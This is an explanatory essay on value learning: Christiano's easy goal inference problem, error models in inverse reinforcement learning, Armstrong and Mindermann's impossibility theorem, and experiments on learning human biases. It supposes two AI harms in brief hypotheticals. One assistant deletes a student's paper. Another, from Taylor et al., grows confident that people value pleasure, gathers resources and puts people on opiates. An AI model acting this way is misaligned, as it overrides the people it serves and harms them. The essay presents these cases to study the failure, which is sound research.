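# Christiano's "The easy goal inference problem is still hard" and the limits of learning values from behaviour

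## The problem and the argument that mistakes must be modelled

The easy goal inference problem is a thought experiment from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. A machine has a complete record of what a person would do in every possible situation, and must work out from it what the person wants. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, posed the problem in a 2015 blog post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, and argued that it was still wide open. People make mistakes, and a record of their behaviour doesn't show which parts are mistakes.

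In November 2018 Rohin Shah, then a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, republished the post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, as part of a sequence called *Value Learning*. He added a short note with what he saw as the main point, that inferring preferences that would let an AI outperform people requires understanding how people are biased, which seems very hard even with infinite data.

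A *policy* specifies what an agent does in every situation it could meet. A *reward function* scores outcomes or actions by how much the agent wants them. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an AI by trial and error to find a policy that scores well on a given reward function. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts from behaviour and searches for the reward function behind it. If a driver keeps taking the longer road along the coast, an IRL method might infer that the driver likes the view.

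That conclusion depends on an assumption about how wants turn into actions. IRL methods typically make one of two, according to Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Either the person always picks the best option, or the person is *Boltzmann rational*: they choose at random but favour better options, with probability proportional to the exponential of an option's value. In symbols,

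P(a | s) ∝ e^Q(s,a)

where Q(s,a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible from then on. If one option is worth 2 and the only alternative is worth 1, a Boltzmann-rational person picks the better one about 73% of the time. Boltzmann rationality is a simple example of an *error model*, an account of how a person's behaviour departs from what would best serve their aims.

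Christiano's post examines a plan with three steps. The AI observes what its user says and does, infers the user's preferences, and then tries to make the world better according to those preferences, perhaps asking questions as it goes. He called the plan "a particularly promising angle on the AI safety problem", partly because researchers could build working systems straight away and see whether their ability to control AI was lagging behind their ability to build it. But he worried about the second step's assumption that a human is an imperfect rational agent whose real values can be separated from the imperfections.

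### What makes the easy problem easy

Christiano isolated that assumption by removing almost every other difficulty. The solver has unlimited computing power and the person's complete policy, a lookup table that lists what they would do after any sequence of observations. It only has to produce "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants".

No real computer could hold such a table. If a person saw one of only two things at each of a hundred moments, the table would need about 10^30 rows for the hundredth moment alone. According to Shah's introductory post for the sequence, *What is ambitious value learning?*, this kind of assumption grants even the data experimenters would get by putting someone in an arbitrarily complicated simulation, with fake memories of their life so far, and watching what they do.

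Each concession removes a difficulty that real systems face. The full table covers every situation, so data never runs short and no situation is unfamiliar. With unlimited computation, the search never gets stuck on a mediocre answer, and the AI never has to act before the inference has finished. The solver only has to approximate human values and can represent them in any form, not just as a reward function. Christiano thought the problem would still be very tough even if the person were making simple decisions in a toy universe.

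The problem is "easy" compared with the one an actual AI would face. Solving it would not produce a working system, but a method that cannot work out what a person wants from the full table is unlikely to do so from a few thousand hours of video.

Imitation, by contrast, is trivial under these conditions, because an AI that only has to behave like the person can look up the row and do what it finds there. Ambitious value learning is more similar to Christiano's problem. It means using human behaviour to learn a reward function that a very capable AI could safely maximise. In a comment under the republished post, Shah equated the two problems, assuming infinite computing power and data, though Christiano's version allows slightly more freedom in the form of the answer.

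### The student and the deadline

Shah and colleagues use an example to show how much depends on the error model. A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks. The student loses sleep over it and misses the deadline anyway. Suppose an AI assistant has watched this and has to help with the next paper.

Most people would attribute the episode to the planning fallacy, the common tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. On that reading, the student wanted to submit on time but underestimated the work. The assistant should then get the student to start earlier, or show them a record of how long the last paper took.

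Hyperbolic discounting, another well-known bias, leads people to give disproportionate weight to immediate rewards, so their preferences can reverse as time passes. People offered a choice between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days typically choose the $110. Thirty days later, when the choice is between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, some of them take the $100. An AI that explained the student's month this way might infer that the long nights of writing were the immediate reward. Shah and colleagues describe an absurd extreme in which the AI deletes the unfinished paper so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

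Under plain rationality, the student always picks the best option and so wanted the lost sleep and the failed attempt, and the assistant should arrange the same again. Boltzmann rationality hardly improves matters, because it treats errors as random and the planning fallacy is a systematic error. Suppose the student can start a paper one or two months ahead, and picks one month for nine papers out of ten. By the Boltzmann formula, these nine-to-one odds mean the student values the late start ln 9, or about 2.2, units more than the early one. The more regularly the student makes the mistake, the stronger the inferred preference for starting late.

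The student behaves the same way in every version of the story, so only the error model determines whether the assistant offers an earlier start date, an empty page or no change at all.

### The argument

Christiano did not number his premises, but the argument comes apart into five.

1. In the long run, people will want AI to make better decisions than the available human experts.
2. A perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces that person's decisions, errors included.
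3. To do better than the person, an AI must discard some of their behaviour as error and keep the rest as evidence of what they want.
4. Predictive accuracy cannot tell a good division of this kind from a bad one.
5. Existing error models are too simple, and a correct one may be as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour.

Christiano writes, "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." Improving the AI's ability to predict people, which machine learning does well, therefore leaves the central task of modelling their mistakes undone.

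The argument assumes that people will want better-than-expert decisions, which is a fairly safe forecast. Christiano granted that IRL is a powerful method where matching an expert is enough. Shah's *Future directions for ambitious value learning* (2018) adds an economic reason to aim higher. If the safe methods can't exceed human performance, developers will probably turn to unsafe methods that can.

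The student example makes the second and third premises easy to defend. A perfect model of the student, used to plan the next paper, would start a month before the deadline and miss it. Running the model a thousand times faster would produce the same plan sooner. Any improvement has to come from something that labels the start date as an error and the wish to submit as a goal, and anything that does this is an error model, even if nobody wrote it down as one.

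### Why better prediction does not settle it

The argument depends most on the fourth premise. In machine learning, people normally choose between models by keeping the one that predicts better. But the student's behaviour could be explained by the planning fallacy and a wish to submit on time, or by perfect rationality and a taste for missed deadlines and little sleep. If both explanations generate exactly the same behaviour, they will score the same on every test that compares predictions with behaviour.

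More data can help choose among error models only once somebody has decided what a mistake looks like, and the lookup table does not contain that decision. The table does include what the student would do after a supervisor produced a log of how long past papers took. If the student would then start two months ahead, the planning fallacy was probably the right diagnosis, but this inference assumes that the student's better-informed choice reveals what the student wants. A student who liked the old routine and gave in to the supervisor would produce the same entry in the table. Mindermann and Armstrong later turned this argument into a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

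In practice, too, a learner can predict behaviour well but infer the wrong goals. Shah and colleagues tested eight versions of a learner on simulated agents in small grid mazes. They measured how often each learner predicted an agent's moves in new mazes, and how much reward a planner could earn by pursuing the goals the learner had inferred. For an agent that planned optimally, the best predictor got 72.4% of the moves right, but its inferred goals earned only 2.6% of the available reward. The worst predictor, which had the correct model of the agent's planning built in, got 25.7% of the moves right, and its inferred goals earned 98.1%. Accuracy is an imperfect measure here, because a maze often offers several equally good moves and a learner gets no credit for predicting one the agent didn't take. Even so, choosing the learner with the highest accuracy would have given the second-worst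 goals of the eight.

In 2015, Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to produce systems that predict human behaviour relatively well and emulate the performance of experts, without any special effort from people who worry about safety. He cared about the problem because he was interested in "the residual", the things one needs to know to control AI beyond what one needs to know to build it. If his forecast is right, we will be able to predict human behaviour well but will still lack a model of human mistakes.

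### How hard an error model is to write

The fifth premise is less certain. The error models Christiano found in IRL research were simple. They assumed either random noise in the observer's view of an expert's behaviour or random choice with a bias towards better actions. He objected that human decisions come from a complicated mess of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, and are nothing like rational choices with added noise. He did not think it would be any easier to describe how people fall short of rationality than to describe their behaviour completely.

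Christiano offered this as a judgement, without proof, but the example of the student suggests why it may be right. The general claim that people underestimate how long things take is simple. But to predict how far this student will underestimate the time this paper takes, a model has to represent the student's thinking, including which earlier papers come to mind, how the student breaks the work into parts, and how much the student wants to believe the answer.

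Christiano conceded that a less detailed error model can still be good enough for a particular job. In sufficiently narrow domains, people behave approximately rationally, a simple error model is approximately right, and goal inference works. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, presents a system that infers an agent's goals even from plans that fail. The system assumes that the agent plans a little way ahead, acts, and then plans again. A calendar program that doubled the student's time estimates would also be using a simple error model.

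Christiano's example of a narrow task was driving from one place to another. He doubted that the approach would extend to designing a city, running a company or setting good policies, where decisions have consequences beyond any simple domain. He left open that somebody might use IRL in simple domains as a building block for something larger, and that this might not even be very complicated, but he did not think it would happen without new ideas. The objection from narrow domains therefore limits where the argument applies, but the argument still holds for the ambitious uses Christiano had in mind.

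### Asking people what they want

Asking people questions doesn't solve the problem. Christiano's three-step plan already allows for questions, and his lookup table already contains the answers, since answering a question is one of the things people do. We would still need to know how far to believe those answers. For example, the student would say the paper will take two weeks, which may be an underestimate.

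Wei Dai, a computer engineer and regular contributor to alignment debates, suggested a more careful way of asking in the comments under *What is ambitious value learning?*. The AI would first learn only how people want to live while they are still working out their values. They might ask for a safe and supportive place to think, talk to one another and solve philosophical problems, with some help from the AI and no other powerful system influencing them. The AI would then work out which future lives fit that description and learn the full reward function from those lives alone.

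Shah replied that the proposal has its own error model, which in effect says that everything people do could be mistaken except what they say about how they want their lives to go. He thought this better than most error models and possibly good enough, but it could still be false. For example, people say they want to be free from manipulation, but they might be better off letting the AI argue with them about what they care about.

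Dai found the translation helpful but "a bit of a stretch". Dai claimed to be almost certainly mistaken about how Dai's own life should go, and to want protection from an AI's arguments only because there was no safe way to listen to them. Shah agreed that the implied error model was incorrect and that the AI would not learn the true reward function, but added that it might still learn one close enough to produce a great future. He also allowed that the language of mistakes misses some useful ways of thinking about the problem.

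That last exchange somewhat weakens the argument. Christiano is still right that every such proposal relies on an error model, including those whose inventors did not think of them that way. But he asked only for a reasonable approximation, and a slightly wrong error model might produce one.

In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah also suggested assuming that what people say and do should mostly agree, with rules for the cases where they conflict. He was optimistic about this idea, though he knew of no work that had tried to resolve such conflicts. The rules would be another error model, because someone would have to decide whether to believe the student's "two weeks" or the student's record.

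### Keeping the AI uncertain

Perhaps the AI does not have to settle on an answer. It could spread its bets over many reward functions and act cautiously. Suppose it gives probability p to the idea that the student fell for the planning fallacy and wants to submit on time (reward function R₁), and probability 1 − p to the idea that the student discounts the future and enjoys the late nights (R₂). If both fit the student's behaviour equally well, Bayes' rule leaves p exactly where it started, however long the AI watches. An AI that maximises expected reward will then maximise

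p R₁ + (1 − p) R₂

which is just another reward function. Whoever chose the starting probabilities also chose the weights.

Shah argued more generally that once an AI has taken in all the available information, it maximises the average of the remaining possibilities, so the original problem comes back. He added that most researchers who work on uncertainty over reward functions do not regard it as a solution to this problem and value it for other reasons.

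One of those reasons is caution. Taylor et al. (2016) observe that an AI might be very careful in dealing with its operators if it believed that they, and only they, knew the right objective. It would stay careful only while it was unsure of the objective itself. If it became confident that humans ultimately value the sensation of pleasure, they warn, it might acquire strong incentives to gather resources and put as many people as possible on opiates. A wrong model of human error can produce that sort of confidence, because it can lead the AI to treat every repeated mistake people make as further evidence for a value they don't hold.

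### Whether there is anything to find

All of this assumes that the student really wants something and that the difficulty is finding out what, but Christiano was not sure of that. He could imagine progress in cognitive science that solved the problem, but he thought the answer was much more likely to be "Your question wasn't well defined." If there were a principled answer to what the human brain is optimising, he suspected it would be something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an AI to pursue on their behalf.

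In his discussion with Dai, Shah tried to get around the worry by proposing to rank every sequence of actions a person could perform and find a reward function that makes the best one optimal. Such a function exists as long as the ranking does, even if the person's actual choices contradict one another. Another commenter objected that "best" is itself a judgement about values, and that anyone drawing up the ranking would be nervous about making mistakes by a standard they could not properly describe. Shah accepted that he was speaking normatively. His construction shows that a suitable reward function can exist, but it gives no way to infer that function from the lookup table.

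Economists have had much the same argument. Traditional economics assumes that people have stable preferences that do not vary with context, and it judges policies by how well they satisfy those preferences. When psychologists showed that real choices are less orderly, a common response was to treat the deviations as mistakes and reconstruct what people would have chosen had they reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this "preference purification". In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, they argue that it implicitly treats a person as a rational agent with proper preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences when the person chooses.

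An error model in IRL similarly assumes that the student has an inner self who knows how long papers take and has a settled view about deadlines and sleep. If no such self exists, improving the error model will not reveal one, and Christiano's assumption that there are real values to extract is false.

*The econ within or the econ above* defends purifying preferences by separating procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural view, purified preferences can exist without belonging to a hidden inner reasoner, but coherence alone often allows several answers about what they are. Once the student knows how long papers take, they cannot coherently keep all three of the wish to submit on time, the wish to sleep and the plan to start a month ahead. Giving up any one of them would restore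 coherence, so the assistant cannot use coherence to work out which one should go, which is what it needed to know.

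## Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result

Christiano argued, but did not prove, that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's aims from their mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved it in work at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that they presented in 2018 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The proof takes two lines. Most of the paper concerns the obvious way around the result, choosing the simplest explanation that fits the behaviour, and they argue that this also fails.

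### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the AI knows about as much as it would with Christiano's lookup table. A person acts in an environment with states, available actions, a starting state and fixed probabilities for what happens after each action, but no built-in rewards. The AI knows all of this and the person's policy π, which gives an action for every state. A state can include everything that has happened so far, so the policy can depend on the person's whole history. Since the AI can already predict everything the person will do, it would learn nothing by watching them for longer.

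A reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state. A *planner* p is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It contains everything about how the person gets from wanting to doing, including skill, false beliefs and bias. The graduate student's planner, given a reward function that favours submitting on time, returns a policy of starting a month ahead and missing the deadline. A *decomposition* of the policy is any pair (p, R) for which

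p(R) = π

The AI has to find the right decomposition, or at least the right R.

Theorem 1 of the paper states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The planner that returns π for every reward function is one such p, which proves the theorem. A complete record of someone's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. It also rules out few planners, because any planner that can produce π will produce it for some reward function.

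Mindermann and Armstrong see this as a case of David Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise. Bayesian inference doesn't supply that premise, because to calculate the behaviour's probability under a given reward function, the AI must average over planners, which requires someone to first specify how probable each planner is.

### Tea and coffee

The smallest example has one state and two actions, taking tea and taking coffee. The person always takes tea. Here are three decompositions of that policy.

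| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What an AI maximising this reward would serve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Indifferent: takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |

All three pairs predict tea every time. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate, and anyone can build such pairs for any policy, however complicated. In the greedy pair, the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.

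Choosing the wrong reward function can lead to high *regret*, the amount of reward a policy loses compared with the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann take their bound on regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which is about agents that see a distorted version of their true reward. If the distortion could be anything, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy. The same bound applies to an AI that knows nothing about the planner.

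The proof reverses the sign of the reward. It starts with the reward function that has the widest gap between the best policy, which earns M, and the worst, which earns m. A policy that earns V has a regret of M − V. If all the rewards change sign, the best possible total becomes −m, the policy earns −V, and its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. For example, suppose either tea is worth 1 and coffee −1, or the reverse, and the AI doesn't know which. An AI that always serves the same drink risks a regret of 2. Tossing a coin brings the expected regret down to 1 in either case, and no policy can guarantee less.

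### Why more observation does not help

Watching the person in other situations does not distinguish the anti-greedy reading from the greedy one. Suppose they like juice too, though less than tea, and the greedy reading assigns 1 to tea, 0.5 to juice and 0 to coffee. It predicts that they choose tea over juice and juice over coffee. The anti-greedy reading assigns −1, −0.5 and 0 and predicts that the person takes whatever has the lowest value, so it predicts the same choices.

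The same holds for every planner. Mindermann and Armstrong define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R). It follows that

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

The pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) therefore produce the same policy from opposite rewards. They give the same action in every state, so no new situation or experiment will distinguish them.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves a related limit on learning about people who use AI systems. An observer who sees only a user's actions cannot identify a certain kind of fixed bias, and the paper recommends active intervention instead. Intervention would not help the AI in Mindermann and Armstrong's setting, because the person's policy already includes their response to any intervention.

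### The ordinary ambiguity of rewards

IRL researchers have long known that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and this ambiguity usually does little harm. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change a person's preferences. When the person acts optimally, researchers can remove much of the remaining ambiguity by watching them in enough different environments.

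Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out how much behaviour reveals about a person who is Boltzmann rational. If the observer knows how the environment works and how heavily the person discounts the future, two reward functions produce the same policy exactly when they differ by

Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)]

where Φ assigns any number to each state, β is the discount factor and s′ is the state that comes next. Over a long run of actions these terms cancel one another and leave an amount that depends only on the starting state. An AI that maximised either reward function in that environment would behave the same way. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended this result to continuous states and actions, with the further proviso that behaviour says nothing about rewards for things that never happen.

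Suppose now that the person takes tea three times out of four, and nothing else depends on the choice. If they are Boltzmann rational, tea is worth ln 3, or about 1.1, more than coffee. Only the absolute level of the two rewards is unknown. Economists set that level by specifying the reward of one action in each state. If coffee is worth 0, tea is worth about 1.1. Kang gives the example of a model of when to replace bus engines, where the analyst specifies the cost of a new engine in advance. Boltzmann rationality rules out the coffee-lover who always picks the wrong drink, because it assumes that people are more likely to choose what they prefer.

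A small change to the assumption can lose much of this information. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning what to do, and assumes only that their average regret shrinks towards zero. An observer can then infer which action the person prefers in each state, but in general not how the other actions compare. Adding the assumption of Boltzmann rationality restores guarantees about the whole reward function. According to the paper, however, this assumption does not respect the limits of human reasoning, since a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would have to estimate the value of every action perfectly.

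False beliefs also make it hard to infer what people want from what they do, since somebody may take the tea because they think the pot contains coffee. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy does not determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor together without further restrictions. Researchers therefore have to supply part of the answer themselves. They can assume that people's beliefs match the true odds, or they can treat the reward as known and recover the beliefs, as with a player who earns 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it.

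### Why simplicity does not help

The planner in the proof of Theorem 1 looks contrived, and scientists normally prefer simpler explanations to contrived ones. Mindermann and Armstrong formalise this preference with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. An AI with a simplicity prior would initially give more probability to decompositions with shorter programs.

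Unfortunately, the degenerate decompositions are almost as short as any decomposition can be. Suppose the shortest program for any decomposition of the person's policy is a million bits long. Applying its planner to its reward function gives π, so a slightly longer program can output π itself. A few more lines turn π into the greedy pair by defining a reward of 1 for the action that π prescribes and 0 for any other, and adding a loop that picks the action with the highest reward. If these additions take 300 bits, the greedy pair needs at most 1,000,300 bits, which is within 300 bits of the minimum. The same argument applies to all three degenerate pairs (Proposition 7).

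Proposition 8 concerns the intended decomposition, the one that matches human judgement about what the person wants and where they go wrong. Putting minus signs in front of its planner and reward function adds almost nothing to the length of its description, however long that is. Simplicity therefore gives the AI hardly any reason to prefer what the person wants to the exact opposite.

Both propositions assume a reasonable programming language, meaning one that can express operations like these briefly. Some such condition is necessary because one could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the intended decomposition. The paper gives no limit on length beyond what seems intuitively low.

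Neither proposition shows that the intended decomposition is longer than the degenerate ones. The intended decomposition might be the million-bit program itself. The paper's claim that it is not close to the minimum is only a conjecture (Conjecture 9) with informal support. To prove it, somebody would first have to define "reasonable", and a good definition would nearly solve the original problem.

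The main argument for the conjecture is that human biases are detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable decomposition has to specify the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, because they treat every action as perfect or, in the anti-greedy case, as the worst available. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people disagree about what is rational. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky found people disagreeing about the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other answer. A decomposition that reflects such judgements contains information about whoever made them, and that information need not be in the policy of the person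 being studied.

Other measures of simplicity don't seem to solve the problem. The paper considers penalizing slow programs as well as long ones. The indifferent pair still does well, since it takes about as long to run as π, and the other two do well if planners can read a reward function's code. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but one could build new degenerate pairs that divide the complexity between the planner and the reward function.

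### Normative assumptions

Yet people regularly judge one another's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*. One such assumption is that people do better than chance at getting what they want. This rules out both the anti-greedy and the indifferent readings of the tea drinker. It doesn't settle whether the student hates or enjoys the late nights, because the student could do better than chance at most things in either case.

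It is an open question how many such assumptions an AI would need. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) describes an optimistic case in which a few labelled examples of biases and preferences are enough. Once the AI has a rough idea of what a preference is, it can make sense of psychology papers, novels and Wikipedia, and learn the rest from them. In his pessimistic case, preferences and biases are too entangled for this to work. He argues, for instance, that being swayed by an irrelevant number is formally very similar to having a taste for something. An AI without the right starting assumptions would then treat a psychology paper as just another piece of human behaviour, and making the AI more intelligent would not fix that.

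### Was the result new, and is it strong?

One of the three NeurIPS reviewers of Mindermann and Armstrong's submission doubted both the regret bound and the simplicity result. The reviewer said that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the bound, and that extending it from distorted rewards to unknown planners took little work. The reviewer considered the failure of simplicity new and important, but thought the proof relied on a strong, unjustified assumption about how complex human biases are, with a constant that seemed chosen to make the proof work. If that constant was large, the degenerate pairs might be only some of an enormous number of fairly simple pairs. After Mindermann and Armstrong replied, the reviewer accepted their explanation of the assumption and raised the paper's score, but still advised them to put less weight on the regret bound.

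These criticisms concern the submitted version. The published paper credits the bound to Everitt and colleagues and presents the complexity of the intended decomposition as a conjecture. It still doesn't give a value for the constant in Proposition 7, so "near the minimum" remains imprecise.

### The comparison with physics

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI safety researcher, argued that the simplicity argument proves too much, because it would also apply to physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe with the laws of nature and the initial conditions. One could instead start with empty initial conditions and a law that lists everything that ever happens, or put the whole history into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. These degenerate theories are nearly as short as the shortest correct one, for the same reason as in Proposition 7, yet few people conclude that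 Occam's razor is useless in physics.

Kokotajlo disputed Conjecture 9, arguing that the simplest way to generate a person's behaviour may be to start with their actual planner and reward function. Any degenerate pair would then have to contain both, hidden inside π, so its description would be slightly longer. The complexity of human biases does not undermine this argument, because the shortest description of human behaviour will be complicated in any case.

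Armstrong agreed that this part of the paper had much weaker formal support than the rest, but he thought the comparison with physics was wrong. In his view, physicists want to predict what happens and what would happen in other circumstances, which for a person means finding π. He saw splitting π into wants and mistakes as a further task, which would remain even if unlimited data and computation had revealed π. He also argued that a reasonable decomposition has to generate both the policy and a detailed account of its biases, so it must be longer than the policy alone unless the biases follow from the policy in some simple way. He allowed that they might, but took nobody having found such a way as evidence against it. Kokotajlo replied that this assumed the point in dispute.

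Shah accepted more of the comparison. He agreed that a search for the shortest accurate combination of laws and initial conditions would probably not produce laws one could use to work out what would have happened under different conditions. He thought that if it did, it would be because the universe really runs on simple laws, but he would be astonished if people really had a reward function in their heads driving their behaviour. Kokotajlo suspected that Occam's razor was insufficient. He thought better theories of the mind might not divide it into a planner and a reward function, which would leave people arguing about which parts an AI should serve and which it should improve on.

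Kokotajlo's objection shows that Conjecture 9 is far from proved, but it is less effective against the sign reversal. He replied that one can add a pair of cancelling minus signs to any theory, so Occam's razor would face the same problem everywhere. But in physics the two versions make the same predictions, so it doesn't matter which one a physicist uses. An AI that learns values discards the planner and maximises only the reward function, so the minus signs no longer cancel. Physicists can also test their laws under new initial conditions, whereas nobody can change a person's reward function while keeping their planner fixed. Paying someone to drink coffee comes close, but only if we assume that they want the money.

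### Looking inside the brain

Theorem 1 is about policies, and two people with the same policy could have different brains. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which this matters. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, and two exactly opposite motives could explain why. She may want to win the money and have judged from the cards that she probably will, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand.

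Her algorithm could show which she wants. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when that chance is below one half, she wants Bob to win. But this works only if the part labelled "chance of winning" really does represent her chance of winning, and her brain has no labels to show which part does.

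Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, asked in a comment on Armstrong's 2020 post whether a perfect model of the brain would help. He guessed that it would not without a way to get from the model to the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. Armstrong agreed in a follow-up. Even with the full wiring diagram, he argued, somebody has to decide which part to call the preferences, and they could draw the boundaries so that the "preferences" only pass signals along and everything else counts as the planner. He suggested ruling out such readings with further assumptions, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs.

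Strictly speaking, Theorem 1 does not cover brain inspection, because inspection adds evidence that the policy does not contain. Inspection might also make the necessary assumptions much easier to state, but it does not remove the need for them.

### What the theorem adds to Christiano's argument

Christiano's post came three years before the NeurIPS paper and contains no theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann make precise his claim that predictive accuracy cannot identify a person's mistakes, and go further by showing that it doesn't rule out any reward function. On his other main claim, that a good error model may be as hard to write as a full model of human behaviour, they offer Conjecture 9 and some evidence. Theorem 1 proves only that some assumptions have to come from outside the data, so a short list of normative assumptions that worked well would refute the pessimistic reading of both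 works without contradicting the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a few minimal assumptions would let an AI infer the rest.

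## What happens when the error model is assumed or learned

An AI that infers what people want has to assume something about their mistakes. Earlier IRL researchers had built particular biases, such as short-sightedness or risk aversion, into their models by hand. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to make weaker assumptions and learn from data how an agent plans, whatever its biases.

### Learning how an agent plans

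They simulated agents in mazes on a 14×14 grid, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One agent planned optimally and five had a systematic bias. The myopic agent could not see distant rewards. The overconfident agent thought its moves were more reliable than they were, and the underconfident agent thought its moves were less reliable than they were. The other two were hyperbolic discounters. The naive one set out for a large reward but gave in to a small one on the way, while the sophisticated one foresaw the temptation and took a longer, more dangerous route to avoid it. Adding Boltzmann noise to each of the six produced six more agents.

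The learner's planner was a neural network with a standard planning algorithm built into its structure. Shah and colleagues trained it on an agent's behaviour to plan as that agent did. They could then hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards until its plans matched what the agent did in a new maze.

They assumed throughout that an agent plans in the same way in similar mazes. That still allows an AI to mistake a person's goals for their opposite, so they added one of two further assumptions. In one version, they gave the learner the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations. It learned the planner from those and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. In the other version, they gave it no rewards but assumed that the agent was close to optimal. They first trained the learner's network on 7,000 simulated examples of optimal behaviour, then adjusted the planner and the rewards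 together to fit the agent's 8,000 demonstrations.

The table gives the share of the available reward that an optimal planner earned by pursuing the inferred goals.

| Learner | Six agents without noise | Six agents with noise | All twelve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assumes the agent is optimal | 87% | 47% | 67.0% |
| Assumes the agent is Boltzmann rational | 75% | 85% | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner from mazes with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 89.5% |
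| Learns planner and rewards together from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86.4% |
| Learns planner and rewards together without that start | 3% | 3% | 2.6% |
| Uses an exact planner instead of a neural network | 96% | 48% | 71.9% |

Learning the planner beat both of the usual assumptions on average, but nearly all its advantage over assuming optimality came from the noisy agents. Without noise, assuming optimality did just as well, even though five of the six agents were biased. Shah and colleagues suspected this was because an agent that eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, however odd its route. That makes the mazes easier than the case of the graduate student who misses every deadline and never reaches the goal. Learning the bias helped most with the noisy hyperbolic discounters, where the learner with known rewards scored over 98% and the Boltzmann assumption scored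 about 76%.

Using a neural network reduced performance. For the optimal agent, the exact planner earned 98.1% of the reward, compared with 86.9% for the learner with known rewards and 88.5% for the joint learner with a near-optimal start. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning biases. However, the exact planner was much less robust, and its score fell to 8.7% when noise was added to the optimal agent.

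The joint learner without a near-optimal start predicted the optimal agent's moves best but recovered almost none of the reward. It scored 2.6% for each of the twelve agents, which suggests that its inferred rewards had little to do with the agent it was observing. It was trained only to make its planner and rewards together produce the right moves, so nothing in the training required the rewards to represent the agent's goals.

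The exact planner predicted those moves worst, partly because of ties between equally good moves. If the goal is up and to the right, going up first may be as good as going right first, so a learner that knows the goal can still guess wrong. A neural network might learn how the agent usually breaks ties and so predict better without learning anything about its goals. Ties therefore make the exact planner look worse than it was, but they don't affect the 2.6%, which measures reward.

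### When the assumption is wrong

An error model is *misspecified* when it differs from how people really choose. Shah and colleagues cite a 2017 post by Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, *Model misspecification and inverse reinforcement learning*, for the warning that a wrong assumption about human error can lead to arbitrarily bad results.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulations to measure how much a wrong error model harms value learning. They took the equation that an optimal planner uses to value its options and changed one part at a time to produce agents that were myopic, optimistic, averse to losses and so on. When the AI treated these agents as Boltzmann rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess.

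In one of their examples, a myopic agent walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far ahead for it to see. An AI that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the agent considered both, and concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. If the agent does the same thing every day, the AI becomes more confident in that conclusion.

In many cases, though, the AI's error model only needed the right type of bias, even if it got the severity wrong. The AI could even confuse two kinds of myopia, a fixed planning horizon and a steep discount rate, and still do better than it did by assuming Boltzmann rationality.

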